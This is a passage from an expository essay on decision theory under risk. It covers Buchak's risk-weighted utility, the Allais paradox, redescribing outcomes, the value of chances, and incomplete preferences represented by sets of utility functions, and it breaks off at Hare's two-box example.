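One can compute expected utility by multiplying each gain by the chance of getting at least that far and adding the results. For the start-up, this comes to 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1, or 4.01, just above the figure for the stable job.

Risk-weighted utility replaces each of those chances, p, with a weight r(p). The function r is the agent's risk function. It runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never falls in between. If outcomes x₁ to xₙ run from worst to best, and Pᵢ is the chance of getting at least xᵢ, the gamble's value is

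u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

If r(p) = p², the start-up scores 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001, or 3.10, and the man takes the stable job. If r(p) is the square root of p, it scores 4.88 and he joins the start-up. His utilities and probabilities are the same in both cases.

Expected utility is the special case where r(p) = p. If r(p) is zero for every p below one, the agent considers only the worst outcome, and if r(p) is one for every p above zero, it considers only the best. If r is strictly increasing, raising the chance of a better outcome always improves a gamble, so the agent respects stochastic dominance.

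An agent with the risk function r(p) = p² values a gamble at the average utility of the worse of two independent draws from it, because the chance that both draws reach some level of utility is the square of the chance that one does. If Bob has this risk function and values money linearly, the flip between nothing and $100 is worth $25 to him.

### The Allais scores

In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Buchak applies the squared function to the Allais gambles, with utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million. Thoma and Weisberg's *Risk writ large* (2017) gives the resulting scores, shown here beside the expected utilities.

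| Gamble | Chance of at least $1 million | Chance of $5 million | Expected utility | Risk-weighted utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: $1 million for certain | 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| B: 10% chance of $5 million, 89% of $1 million | 99% | 10% | 1.09 | 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901 |
| C: 11% chance of $1 million | 11% | 0% | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| D: 10% chance of $5 million | 10% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |

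An expected utility maximiser with these utilities picks B and D, while the risk-weighting agent picks A and D, as most people do. They differ because the risk-weighting agent gives a percentage point more weight near certainty. Raising the chance of at least $1 million from 99% to 100% adds 0.0199 to the weight, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds 0.0021, about a tenth as much.

The result holds for a range of utilities. With the squared function, an agent picks A and D whenever going from nothing to $5 million is worth between 1.21 and 2.99 times as much as going from nothing to $1 million.

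The details of the formula matter because a concern for the whole gamble could also lead to the opposite of the Allais choices. Kendiukhov (2026), in *On The Independence Axiom*, defends the Allais choices partly by saying that someone with a large safety net in the rest of a gamble can reasonably take more risk. A commenter pointed out that this reverses the Allais pattern, in which people take less risk when the rest of the gamble pays a million.

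### A rule for choosing or a description of choices

The economist John Quiggin published the formula in 1982, before Buchak used it, under the name "anticipated utility". Economists now call theories of this kind rank-dependent, because the weight on an outcome depends on its rank among the gamble's possible outcomes. Quiggin took probabilities as given, whereas Buchak starts from the agent's own degrees of belief. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used similar weights in their cumulative prospect theory of 1992. In their theory, people also judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and a loss matters more to them than an equal gain.

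These earlier theories were meant to describe how people choose, and a theory can accurately describe foolish choices. Kendiukhov counts them as evidence that independence is too strict a standard, since several research programmes ended up relaxing it. Elliott Thornley objected in the comments on *On The Independence Axiom* that Quiggin, Tversky and Kahneman weren't proposing standards of rationality, and named Buchak as someone who was. Kendiukhov replied that the convergence matters whatever each author intended. But the descriptive theories converge on the claim that people violate independence, which defenders of the axiom already accept.

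Buchak's own formula can be used either as psychology or as a standard. Neth (2019), in *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude*, uses it as psychology and doesn't defend it as a standard. In one of Neth's examples, a man who values money linearly will pay at most 10 cents for a bet that wins a dollar if a coin lands heads. If he doesn't mind whether the dollar is on heads or tails, he must think the two equally likely. His belief in heads is then 1/2, so the price shows that his r(1/2) is 0.1, not that he thinks heads has a 10% chance.

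### What replaces independence

Buchak replaces independence with another restriction, which some coin-toss gambles from *Risk and Tradeoffs* illustrate. In each row below, the second gamble pays $10 less on heads and $20 more on tails. The scores are for an agent who values money linearly and has r(1/2) = 1/3.

| First gamble (heads / tails) | Score | Second gamble (heads / tails) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
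| $10 / $150 | 56.67 | $0 / $170 | 56.67 |
| $110 / $150 | 123.33 | $100 / $170 | 123.33 |
| $10 / $50 | 23.33 | $0 / $70 | 23.33 |
| $110 / $50 | 70 | $100 / $70 | 80 |

An expected utility maximiser who is indifferent in the first three rows must be indifferent in the fourth. The first two rows show that the step from $0 to $10 is worth as much to her as the step from $100 to $110, so she can swap one for the other anywhere. The risk-weighting agent can't, because she cares more about the worse result. In the first three rows that result is heads, and it takes an extra $20 on tails to make up for $10 on heads. In the fourth row it is tails, so the extra $20 improves the result she cares about most. Buchak compares this with a view about fairness on which one may take $20 from the best-off person to give $10 to the worst-off, but not the other way round.

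Her axiom therefore requires consistent tradeoffs only among comonotonic gambles, which are gambles that share the same ordering of the possible states of the world from worst to best. Within a group of such gambles, each state keeps a fixed weight, so the agent behaves like an expected utility maximiser. The Allais gambles are not all comonotonic, because ticket 1 pays less than tickets 12 to 100 in gamble B but more in gamble C.

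A further axiom rules out the possibility that the agent is merely a pessimist, who thinks heads more likely whenever heads would be bad for her. If she would rather have the better of two prizes on one event than on another, she must make the same choice whatever the prizes are, with the rest of the gamble held fixed. Her ranking of events by likelihood then can't depend on what she stands to win. Buchak proves that preferences satisfying the axioms determine the agent's probabilities and risk function uniquely, and the agent's utilities up to the choice of zero and unit. Like von Neumann and Morgenstern, Buchak can therefore derive these numbers from preferences without assuming that they exist in anyone's head.

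### Betweenness and smooth preferences

Other theorists have looked for a weaker version of independence that stays closer to the original. Under betweenness, an agent that is indifferent between two gambles is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. In the triangle diagram, the indifference lines are then still straight but can have different slopes.

Risk-weighting agents violate betweenness. With the squared function, Bob is indifferent between a sure $25 and the flip between nothing and $100. Suppose a second coin decides which of these he gets. He then has a 25% chance of nothing, a 50% chance of $25 and a 25% chance of $100. He values this at 0.5625 × 25 + 0.0625 × 75, or $18.75, so he would pay up to $6.25 to avoid tossing a coin between two options he considers equally good. Bottomley and Williamson (2024), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, regard betweenness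 as a compelling requirement of rationality that philosophers have overlooked, and count this kind of violation against Buchak's theory.

Someone can defend the Allais choices without accepting Bob's aversion to the second coin. One formula that satisfies betweenness gives each outcome a weight that depends only on how good the outcome is. It multiplies each utility by its probability and its weight, adds these up, and divides by the total of the weighted probabilities. Suppose winning nothing has a weight of 11, both prizes have a weight of 1, and the utilities are still 0, 1 and 2. A scores 1 and B scores 1.09/1.10, or 0.991, so the agent picks A. C scores 0.11/9.90, or 0.011, and D scores 0.2/10, or 0.02, so the agent picks D.

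Machina took a more general approach in 1982. He asked what remains of expected utility if preferences are merely smooth, meaning that a gamble's value has no jumps or kinks as its probabilities change. A small enough piece of a smooth curve looks like a straight line. Similarly, an agent with smooth preferences ranks small changes to any given gamble as if it were maximising expected utility. The utility function it appears to use, which Machina called a local utility function, can differ from one gamble to another.

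The squared risk function is smooth in this sense when the possible prizes are fixed. With the Allais utilities, a gamble's score is (1 − p₁)² + p₃², where p₁ is the chance of nothing and p₃ the chance of $5 million. Near gamble B, the agent weighs small changes in the probabilities as if the step from nothing to $1 million were worth 9.9 times the step from $1 million to $5 million. Near gamble D, it weighs them as if the two steps were worth the same.

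Machina's result means that economists can keep many of their tools when they give up independence. For example, if every local utility function rises with money, the agent respects stochastic dominance, and if each also has diminishing returns, the agent is risk averse. The result gives no reason for or against violating independence. It is also of little help with the Allais problem, where the two choices are far apart in the triangle and the agent's local utilities can differ between them.

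### Growth of wealth over time

Kendiukhov offers another example of sensible behaviour that is supposed to violate independence. It comes from ergodicity economics, a programme led by the physicist Ole Peters, in which an agent tries to maximise the long-run growth rate of its wealth.

An agent can repeatedly take a bet that gains 50% of its stake if a coin lands heads and loses 40% if it lands tails. The average result is a gain of 5% of the stake. But if the agent stakes all its wealth each time, one head and one tail multiply that wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, so it loses about 5% per round in the long run. After 50 heads and 50 tails, $100 has become 52 cents. If the agent instead stakes a quarter of its wealth each round, its wealth grows by about 0.6% per round, the highest long-run growth rate possible with this bet. Choosing the stake that maximizes long-run growth is called the Kelly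 criterion.

Commenters replied that all this is expected utility maximisation. When each round multiplies wealth by some factor, the logarithm of wealth grows by the logarithm of that factor, and over many rounds its average growth per round approaches the factor's expected logarithm. An agent that maximises long-run growth therefore makes the same choices as one that maximises the expected logarithm of its final wealth. The logarithm is an ordinary utility function, so an agent that maximises its expected value satisfies independence.

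Kendiukhov answered that the two agents choose differently when gains and losses are fixed sums that don't grow with wealth. Ergodicity economics then recommends judging a gamble by its average dollar payoff. Someone with $100 should accept a coin flip between winning $60 and losing $50, because she gains $5 on average. With logarithmic utility, she should refuse, because taking the flip is worth the same to her as having about $89 for certain. Kendiukhov concludes that the ranking of two gambles can reverse if a component they share changes from one that compounds to one that adds. A commenter responded that the two rules agree on small bets, where the logarithm is nearly a straight line. On large bets, logarithmic utility makes the agent more cautious, which protects her from ruin and so arguably serves long-run growth better.

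The commenters have the stronger argument. Whether wealth compounds or adds, the agent maximises a probability-weighted average, so independence holds within either setting. The agent's preferences reverse only if it switches from one average to the other, and it may then rank the same two distributions of final wealth differently depending on the process that produced them. Kendiukhov accepts this, and says that the preference is over outcomes together with the dynamics behind them. But such an agent is no longer ranking lotteries over wealth, and it gives up reduction rather than independence.

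### Many gambles taken together

A more serious challenge for Buchak is that nobody faces just one gamble. The economist Paul Samuelson offered a colleague a coin flip between winning $200 and losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. An expected utility maximiser cannot have both preferences if he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach over the hundred bets. *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (Thoma 2019) shows that a risk-weighting agent can. With linear utility and the squared function, one bet scores −$25, so the agent refuses it. Two bets score −$12.50, three score about $9, and a hundred score more than $4,000.

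Thoma turns this apparent success into an objection. Real people expect to face small gambles throughout their lives. An agent that takes this into account is choosing whether to add one more bet to a long series, in which good and bad luck largely cancel. By the hundredth bet, one more adds about $46 to the score, close to the average gain of $50. A risk-weighting agent that looks ahead and keeps to its plans should therefore accept nearly every small bet that an expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would accept.

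Buchak could allow agents to consider each gamble on its own. Thoma replies that their choices would then depend on how they happen to divide up their decisions, and the risk function would no longer describe a stable attitude to risk. This objection is a difficulty for Buchak's theory because much of its appeal comes from accounting for ordinary people's caution about small stakes.

This argument has much less force against caution about large gambles. Suppose the agent has already accepted the hundred small bets and is now offered a single coin flip between winning $200,000 and losing $100,000. On its own, this flip scores −$25,000. Adding it to the small bets lowers the total score by about $24,600, so the small bets barely make the flip more attractive. Luck cancels out only across many gambles of similar size, and most people face few choices as large as a career or a house. *Can risk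 aversion survive the long run?* (Wilkinson 2021) examines the whole class of arguments that rely on long sequences of choices and concludes that they don't defeat theories like Buchak's.

Thoma and Weisberg raise a different problem, which applies even to a single large gamble. Winning a million dollars isn't a final outcome, because the winner may still fall ill or lose the money in a lawsuit. An expected utility maximiser can ignore this and use the average utility of a life with the money, since averaging in two steps gives the same answer as averaging in one. A risk-weighting agent can't do this, because the two calculations can give different answers. For instance, a gamble with equal chances of utilities 0, 1 and 2 scores 5/9 with the squared function. If we first replace the two worse outcomes with their combined risk-weighted value of 1/4, the score falls to 4/9. Buchak accepts that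 her formula applies only to final outcomes, described in full.

Thoma and Weisberg therefore replace each prize in the Allais gambles with a bell curve of possible lives, centred on utility 0, 1 or 2. They set the standard deviation at 0.2, a fifth of the utility that the first million adds. With the squared function, A now scores 0.887 and B 0.900, while C scores −0.079 and D −0.073. The agent picks B and D, as an expected utility maximiser would, because A is no longer a sure thing.

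Changing the risk function doesn't help much. Thoma and Weisberg tried other powers of p and found none that restores the Allais choices at this standard deviation. At a standard deviation of 0.1, powers between 2.05 and about 2.9 work, but only if the agent is all but certain, to more than twenty decimal places, that its life with the million will be better than the life it expected without the money. They consider even squaring p extreme, since someone who values money linearly and squares p would refuse a coin flip between losing $100 and winning $299.

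Buchak (2017) makes two responses in *Replies to Commentators*, one of which is to change the model. She lowers the utility of $5 million to 1.3 and makes the curves lopsided, arguing that a million dollars mainly protects people from the worst outcomes. The squared function then yields the Allais choices with a spread that she gives as 0.17. But 0.17 is the scale parameter of the lopsided curve, which is narrower than a bell curve with the same parameter. The lopsided curve's standard deviation is about 0.106, close to the value that Thoma and Weisberg had called implausible. The chance that life with the million turns out no better than the average life without it is still only about one in three million.

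Buchak's other response is stronger. People answer the Allais question as a thought experiment, in which a million dollars simply stands for something good. Researchers have found the same pattern with prizes such as health, which people value for its own sake. People's reasoning is sound, and her formula captures it, if they really face the simple choice. If they really face the complicated one, they have misapplied reasoning that is sound for the simple one. This response preserves her claim that expected utility theory leaves out an intelligible way of pursuing one's ends. But it also implies that someone offered the real millions, with the rest of a life still uncertain, may have no good reason to choose as most people say they would.

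## The view that finer outcomes restore expected utility

Buchak explains the Allais choices by changing the formula that turns outcomes and chances into the value of a gamble. Another reply is to keep the expected utility formula and count disappointment as part of the outcome. Winning nothing with gamble B, after turning down a sure million, is then worse than winning nothing with gamble D.

### How bad the disappointment has to be

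Write u(0*) for the utility of winning nothing after turning down a sure million, and set plain nothing at 0 and $1 million at 1. The preference for D over C then requires only that u(5), the utility of $5 million, is above 1.1. The preference for A over B requires

1 > 0.10u(5) + 0.89 + 0.01u(0*), or u(0*) < 11 − 10u(5).

If $5 million is worth 1.2, the disappointment must be at least as bad as the first million is good. If $5 million is worth 2, as in Buchak's example, it must be more than nine times as bad. So the reply is most believable for people who would get little out of the extra $4 million.

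The bad feeling could be regret, which comes from comparing the result with what the other gamble would have paid, or disappointment, which comes from comparing it with what the same gamble might have paid. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, check both explanations against formal theories of these feelings. Regret explains the preferences poorly if a single ticket settles both gambles. On ticket 1, choosing D over C costs the agent a million, as does choosing B over A, so the regret is the same in both choices. The regret can differ if the agent never learns the ticket number. Someone who wins nothing with B knows that A would have paid, but someone who wins nothing with D has only a 1 in 90 chance of having missed C's million.

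Disappointment accounts for the Allais choices better. In a theory that David Bell published in 1988, the penalty grows with how far a gamble's payoff falls below its average. B pays $1.39 million on average and D pays $0.5 million, so winning nothing is more disappointing with B, and a very cautious agent picks A and D. Baccelli and Mongin object that the penalty on one ticket depends on what the gamble pays on the others. The theory therefore reproduces the Allais choices by violating the principle that the finer outcomes were meant to preserve.

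A defender can answer that the principle fails only for gambles over money, and should apply only to gambles whose outcomes include everything the agent cares about. But when outcomes are described this finely, the two Allais choices no longer have the same structure, so the principle doesn't connect them. It permits the common answers but gives no reason to expect them.

### A parent with one treat

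A parent has one indivisible treat, and a son and a daughter who would enjoy it equally. She is indifferent between giving it to her son and to her daughter, but she would rather toss a coin than do either. The economist Peter Diamond raised a problem of this kind in 1967, and Machina later told it as a story about a mother and her children.

Her preference violates independence. Mixing each of the two gifts, half and half, with a gift to the son gives the coin toss in one case and a certain gift to the son in the other. Since she is indifferent between the two gifts, independence requires her to be indifferent between the mixtures. The toss's expected utility is also the average of two equal numbers, so it can't exceed either.

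Buchak's risk-weighted utility theory doesn't help here, because it never values a gamble above its best outcome. In *Counterfactual Desirability*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) count this as a limitation.

Describing outcomes more finely solves the problem easily. "My daughter gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "my daughter gets the treat because I picked her". If the treat is worth 10 and fairness is worth 1, the toss is worth 11, while giving the treat to either recipient without a toss is worth 10.

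The same description explains why a parent who prefers a coin toss to giving the treat outright doesn't toss again once the coin has come up for her daughter, a puzzle that Machina discussed. After the toss, giving the daughter the treat is the fair thing to do. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, add that a second toss would itself be unfair. If the parent tosses again only when the daughter wins, the son's overall chance rises to three-quarters.

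### When nobody can be disappointed

Suppose that the Allais prizes go to a charity, and that the person choosing will never learn what it received. She can't be disappointed by the result or regret it, so if she still picks A and D, those feelings can't explain her choices.

Many people might not pick A and D here. A large charity can do about as much good with its fifth million as with its first, and B gives it $390,000 more than A on average. But someone who does pick A and D needs some other difference between the outcomes, such as the charity having run an avoidable risk of getting nothing. The philosopher Paul Weirich proposed in 1986 that an option's risk should count as one of its consequences. This handles the charity case, but it makes a fact about the rest of the gamble part of the outcome, and independence was supposed to make such facts irrelevant.

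Such a change doesn't affect the parent's reason. Even if her children never find out how she decided, the toss will still have given each of them a chance. Fairness is therefore a better candidate than disappointment for a difference between outcomes that doesn't depend on anyone's feelings.

### If any difference may count

The same method can rescue preferences that nobody wants to defend. The candidate in Gustafsson's money pump had cyclic preferences among a full, an associate and an assistant professorship. Suppose we treat the full professorship as two outcomes, depending on which post he turned down to get it. His ranking is then perfectly consistent:

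1. the full professorship instead of the associate post
2. the associate post
3. the assistant post
4. the full professorship instead of the assistant post

The money pump also no longer works, because it relies on the candidate paying for the same thing he could have kept for free. If any difference between outcomes may count, every pattern of choice satisfies the axioms. Raiffa complained in 1968 that on this approach "no longer is zero the same as zero". The psychologist Amos Tversky warned in 1975 that, without constraints on outcomes, the theory becomes empty both as a description of choice and as a guide to it.

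In his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*, the philosopher John Broome proposed limiting how finely outcomes are divided by treating two as distinct if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. It is rational to care whether one's children had a fair chance, so the parent has two outcomes where there seemed to be one. The candidate presumably has no good reason to care which post he turned down, so his preferences remain cyclic. Under this rule the axioms again forbid some preferences, but which ones they forbid depends on a prior judgement about what it is rational to care about. Two people who disagree about whether disappointment is sensible to avoid will disagree about whether the Allais choices violate independence.

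James Dreier objected to the limit because a preference that could be rational may not be one the agent has. Someone might pick A and D because he misjudged the odds, and a reason he never had should not excuse him. One alternative is to separate outcomes only when the agent actually prefers one to the other. Baccelli and Mongin think this is the better rule but doubt that anyone can apply it to the Allais paradox. A person can say she wanted to avoid regret without meaning that she divides up the outcomes as the theorist does.

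Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, rejects any such limit. He imagines an agent who prefers one outcome to another although rationality requires indifference, and who pays to get the one she prefers. Under Broome's rule, she violates expected utility theory. Schwarz thinks she does what she should, given what she wants, and that only her desire is irrational. He accepts that the theory then rules out no behaviour, because for any behaviour, an agent could have the sole aim of behaving that way. He thinks economists need a narrower theory because they want to predict what people buy, while philosophers ask how goals and beliefs together should guide action.

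Schwarz's position is coherent, but it means we can no longer use independence to test choices alone. The axiom can still show that a person's choices don't fit her aims. If a donor cares only about how much money the charity receives, and she picks A and D, she can't reconcile her choices with independence by describing the outcomes more finely.

### Lotteries that could not exist

Even well-chosen outcomes are a problem for von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. It requires the agent to rank every lottery over the outcomes, including those that give a single outcome for certain, but some of the new outcomes can occur only in particular lotteries.

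Suppose an interviewer wants to measure how bad it is to win nothing after refusing a sure million. The usual method is to ask what chance of winning $5 million, with this bad outcome otherwise, would be exactly as good as getting plain nothing for certain. But that choice doesn't include a sure million, so the bad outcome can't occur. If she adds a sure million to the options, then taking nothing also means turning down a million, so plain nothing is no longer available.

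The parent's case is worse because the theorem requires a lottery that can't exist. The lottery would have to be certain to result in "my daughter gets the treat after a fair toss", but a toss that only the daughter can win isn't fair.

Under expected utility theory, people already have to consider some strange gambles. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the example of a coin toss that determines tomorrow's weather. No coin can do this, but one can imagine it. But a fair toss with only one possible winner is a contradiction, so it is hard to see what a preference about it would be.

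One solution is to use the version of the theory developed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which preferences are between propositions, such as "I go swimming with friends". That proposition is true if I swim and get cramp or if I swim and don't, and its utility is the average for these two cases, weighted by how likely each is if I swim. The agent never has to attach an arbitrary probability to an outcome. A weaker axiom replaces independence: if two propositions can't both be true, "one or the other" ranks between them. The coin toss then ranks between "I toss and my son wins" and "I toss and my daughter wins", and the parent may prefer both of these to a gift without a toss. One drawback is that the agent's preferences no longer determine utilities up to the choice of zero and unit.

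Bradley and Stefánsson build on this version because they think labelling an outcome "fair" doesn't explain what makes it fair. They add propositions about what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. The son's loss is less bad because he would have won on tails, and winning nothing with B is worse because A would have paid a million. Their explanation of both cases is that the value of what happens can depend on what could have happened.

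*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) takes a similar approach but keeps the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, applying them to complete lists of what each available option would have led to. Preferences such as the Allais choices can satisfy the axioms over these lists while violating them over actual results.

### Chances as objects of value

Stefánsson and Bradley (2015), in *How Valuable are Chances?*, propose that people can reasonably value chances for their own sake. They reject Chance Neutrality, the principle that once we know whether something happened, it shouldn't matter how likely it was. The principle often seems right. *Chance Neutrality and the Swamping Problem for Reliabilism* (2017) gives the example of someone who finds a lottery ticket and hopes it comes from a small lottery, where it would have a better chance of winning. Once she knows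 the ticket has won, it would be irrational to care which lottery it came from.

In one of Stefánsson and Bradley's counterexamples, a father plans to give a spare watch to one of his children. His other child, Bob, doesn't want the watch but is outraged. When the father tosses a coin for it instead, Bob is satisfied. Since Bob has no use for the watch, he can't value the chance as a way of getting it. One could call the results "no watch, fairly" and "no watch, unfairly", but the first is fair only because Bob had a chance. Stefánsson and Bradley therefore prefer to include the chances in the outcome explicitly.

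They also prove what Chance Neutrality implies. In Jeffrey's theory, the value of a lottery is

the sum, over its prizes, of (value of winning that prize in that lottery) × (the agent's degree of belief that she will win it).

An agent who knows the chances should have degrees of belief that match them. Otherwise, she would sometimes choose a lottery that gives her a lower chance of the same prize. By Chance Neutrality, winning a prize in a lottery is worth the same as the prize itself. The value of a lottery is then the average value of its prizes, weighted by their chances, and independence follows.

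Without Chance Neutrality this derivation fails, but independence may still be true. An agent can value chances for their own sake and still satisfy independence, and Stefánsson and Bradley say that they are arguing against neutrality, not independence. They reject the claim that every rational agent must value a lottery at the average value of its prizes. Their view can therefore accommodate the parent, who violates independence when we describe the outcomes only by who gets the treat, and also the donor, if she cares that the charity was certain to receive something.

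The proposal is more informative if chances have diminishing value, so that a 50% chance of a good is worth more than half as much as the good itself. Suppose a chance is worth the square root of its probability. Giving the gift to one child for certain then scores 1, while tossing a coin between two children gives each a chance worth 0.71, for a total of 1.41.

Bradley (2016), in *Ellsberg's Paradox and the value of chances*, uses diminishing value to explain a different pattern, which Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. Many people would rather bet on an urn they know is half red than on one whose mix of colours they don't know. If the second urn is equally likely to be all red or all black, the chance of winning a bet on red is either one or zero. On the square-root rule, these chances are worth 0.5 on average, while the known half-chance is worth 0.71.

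The same rule does not fit the Allais choices. Raising a chance from 99% to 100% adds 0.005 to its value, and raising it from 10% to 11% adds 0.015, but the Allais choices require the last percentage point to matter more. In their later paper, Bradley and Stefánsson explain those choices by a wish to avoid regret or to eliminate the risk of winning nothing. People might well value chances of money differently from chances of a treat, and Stefánsson and Bradley suggest studying each kind of good separately. But if the value of chances can take any shape, the proposal can fit almost any ranking of lotteries, so it needs a limit, as Broome's did.

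## The view that some outcomes cannot be compared

Risk-weighted utility and finer descriptions of outcomes both keep the completeness axiom, but other theorists drop it. They hold that a rational agent may neither prefer one of two outcomes to the other nor find them equally good, so they must explain how such an agent should choose between lotteries over those outcomes.

### Lawyer or poet

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, give the example of someone choosing between becoming a lawyer and becoming a poet. Law would pay better and poetry would be more fulfilling, and she has no exact rate at which she would trade pay for fulfilment. She prefers neither career to the other. If the law firm then raises its offer by $1, she prefers the new offer to the old one, but she still doesn't prefer it to being a poet.

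This is a preferential gap, and it can't be indifference. If she found the two careers equally good, they would have the same utility. Law with an extra dollar has a higher utility than law without it, so she would have to prefer it to poetry. Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, illustrates the difference with money and drinks. A dollar bill and four quarters are equally good, so adding a penny to either makes it the better of the two. But a little sugar may improve a cup of tea without making it better than a cup of coffee.

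Someone who cannot compare some amounts of two goods may still be able to compare others. In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman (2023) describes a collector who would happily give up one matchstick for a hundred marbles. But she cannot decide whether to trade two marbles for four matchsticks, and she still cannot decide when the offer rises to five. Similarly, a large enough raise might settle the career choice.

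Philosophers often call such options incommensurable, but the word has two meanings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, some authors use it for options that we can rank without being able to say how much better one is. Others, including Joseph Raz, use it only for options that we can't rank at all, and only these options violate completeness.

### Why allow gaps

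Aumann thought that real people violate completeness, as they do other axioms, but he also found completeness hard to accept even as an ideal. In 1986 Raz called resistance to small improvements the "mark of incommensurability". We can therefore test whether someone is indifferent between two options or has a gap in their preferences by improving one option slightly and seeing whether they then prefer it.

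The test can't by itself rule out ignorance, because someone might have an exact rate of exchange between pay and fulfilment that she hasn't discovered. Lederman replies that for some people, more thought or years with an analyst would not reveal that their values favour one side. Schoenfield asks how many days of pleasant weather a mediocre piece of art is worth, and doubts that there is an answer. Someone can want both pay and fulfilment without being committed to a rate of exchange between them, so it is hard to see why she must have one.

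John Broome has suggested that in such cases it may be vague which option is better. Schoenfield points out that the difficulty about risk remains, since an agent may be certain that neither result is definitely better and still need to know what to do. The main argument against incomparability is Gustafsson's money pump for completeness, which depends on his disputed premise about caution.

### Sets of utility functions

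Since no single utility function can represent a gap, the standard approach uses a set of them. For the would-be lawyer, each function could stand for one reasonable rate of exchange between pay and fulfilment. Lotteries are then ranked by unanimity:

- The agent prefers X to Y if every function gives X at least as much expected utility as Y, and some function gives it more.
- It is indifferent if every function gives X and Y the same expected utility.
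- It has a gap if one function gives X more and another gives Y more.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that an agent that satisfies the other standard axioms always has such a set of utility functions. The agent considers X at least as good as Y if and only if every function in the set gives X at least as much expected utility. The theorem covers any finite list of prizes and any infinite collection that forms a compact metric space, such as all sums from $0 to $1 million. Aumann had proved a weaker result, in which a single function gives X more utility than Y whenever the agent prefers X. That function also ranks the pairs that the agent leaves unranked, so it can't be used to identify them.

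Schoenfield uses a slightly stricter rule, on which X is better only if every function gives it a higher value. Suppose one function gives no weight to pay and another gives it some. Law with an extra dollar is then better than law without it on the rule of Dubra and colleagues, but not on Schoenfield's.

The theorem needs a different version of continuity from von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Suppose two functions score X at (10, 10), Y at (4, 6) and Z at (0, 0), so X is better than Y and Y is better than Z. A lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise scores 10p on both functions. The agent prefers Y if p is 40% or less and the lottery if p is 60% or more. For any p in between, the functions disagree and the agent cannot rank the two, so no lottery between X and Z is exactly as good as Y. The replacement axiom requires only that if each lottery in one sequence is at least as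 good as its counterpart in another, and both sequences converge, then the first limit is at least as good as the second.

An interviewer who tried to measure Y's utility would therefore find a range. Manzini and Mariotti (2008), in *On the Representation of Incomplete Preferences over Risky Alternatives*, extend this idea by representing options as intervals of utility. But under the usual rule for intervals, an agent prefers one option to another only if the first option's entire interval lies above the second's. The intervals for law and for law with an extra dollar would almost certainly overlap, so the agent would have no preference for the extra dollar. A set of utility functions avoids this problem because each function can rank the higher salary above the lower one.

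Unanimity also preserves independence. Suppose a function in the set gives X an expected utility d higher than Y's. If we mix X and Y each with Z, giving X and Y the same probability p, Z adds the same amount to both mixtures, so their expected utilities differ by pd. Since p is above zero, the function ranks the mixtures as it ranks X and Y. This holds for every function in the set, so the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers X's mixture to Y's, and if it cannot compare X and Y, it cannot compare the mixtures. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, extends this to agents whose probabilities are also imprecise and again finds that only the difference between two lotteries matters.

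An agent of this kind therefore can't prefer A to B and D to C in the Allais problem. But it could have a gap in both choices and pick A and D without violating anything. That would fit people who feel torn about the gambles, but not people who would pay to have A instead of B and D instead of C.

### What a coin toss adds

Gaps make it less obvious what counts as an acceptable choice when there are more than two options. Suppose that two utility functions score the options as follows:

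| Option | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 5 | 5 |

The agent cannot rank any two of A, B and C. It prefers neither A nor B to C, because each scores lower than C on one of the functions. But a coin toss between A and B scores higher than C on both, so the agent prefers the toss to C. Any lottery between A and B that gives A a chance of between 40% and 60% is also better than C.

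So no other single option beats C, but C isn't the best by either function. The philosopher Isaac Levi had discussed this possibility, and *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* (Doody 2019) illustrates it with three desserts. An apple pie is the most delicious and the least healthy, and a bowl of blueberries is the healthiest and the least delicious. A cantaloupe cake is only slightly healthier than the pie and only slightly more delicious than the blueberries. A diner may have no preference between any two of them, but every reasonable way of weighing health against taste may put either the pie or the blueberries first.

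If an agent may choose anything that no other option beats, it may choose C when it has no coin. With a coin, it may not, because both functions rank C below an available alternative. A rule that the choice must be best on at least one function excludes C with or without the coin, since a lottery can't score higher on any one function than the better of its prizes.

The second standard has its own problem. If C scores (6, 6), it is still not the best option by either function, but it is best by their average, on which C scores 6 and A and B score 5. Adding this average to the set makes C acceptable, even though it changes none of the agent's preferences between lotteries, because whenever both functions rank two lotteries the same way, so does their average. Which options are best by some function therefore depends on whether we include averages, as well as on the agent's preferences. If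 we include all averages, an option is best by some function exactly when no lottery over the available options scores higher on every function. C then passes if it scores (6, 6) and fails if it scores (4, 4).

All this assumes that the coin toss is better than C. Someone who accepts Negative Dominance would deny this. According to that principle, one lottery is preferred to another only if some outcome of the first is preferred to some outcome of the second.

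### Two boxes and $20

Caspar Hare posed a harder problem about gaps and chances in *Take the sugar* (2010). In Doody's version, from *Hard Choices Made Harder*, a fair coin toss has determined which of two closed boxes contains a voucher for a skiing trip and which contains one for a beach holiday. The larger box also contains $20. The agent has a gap between the two trips, and adding $20 to either one doesn't remove it.

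| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger box | Skiing trip and $20 | Beach holiday and $20 |
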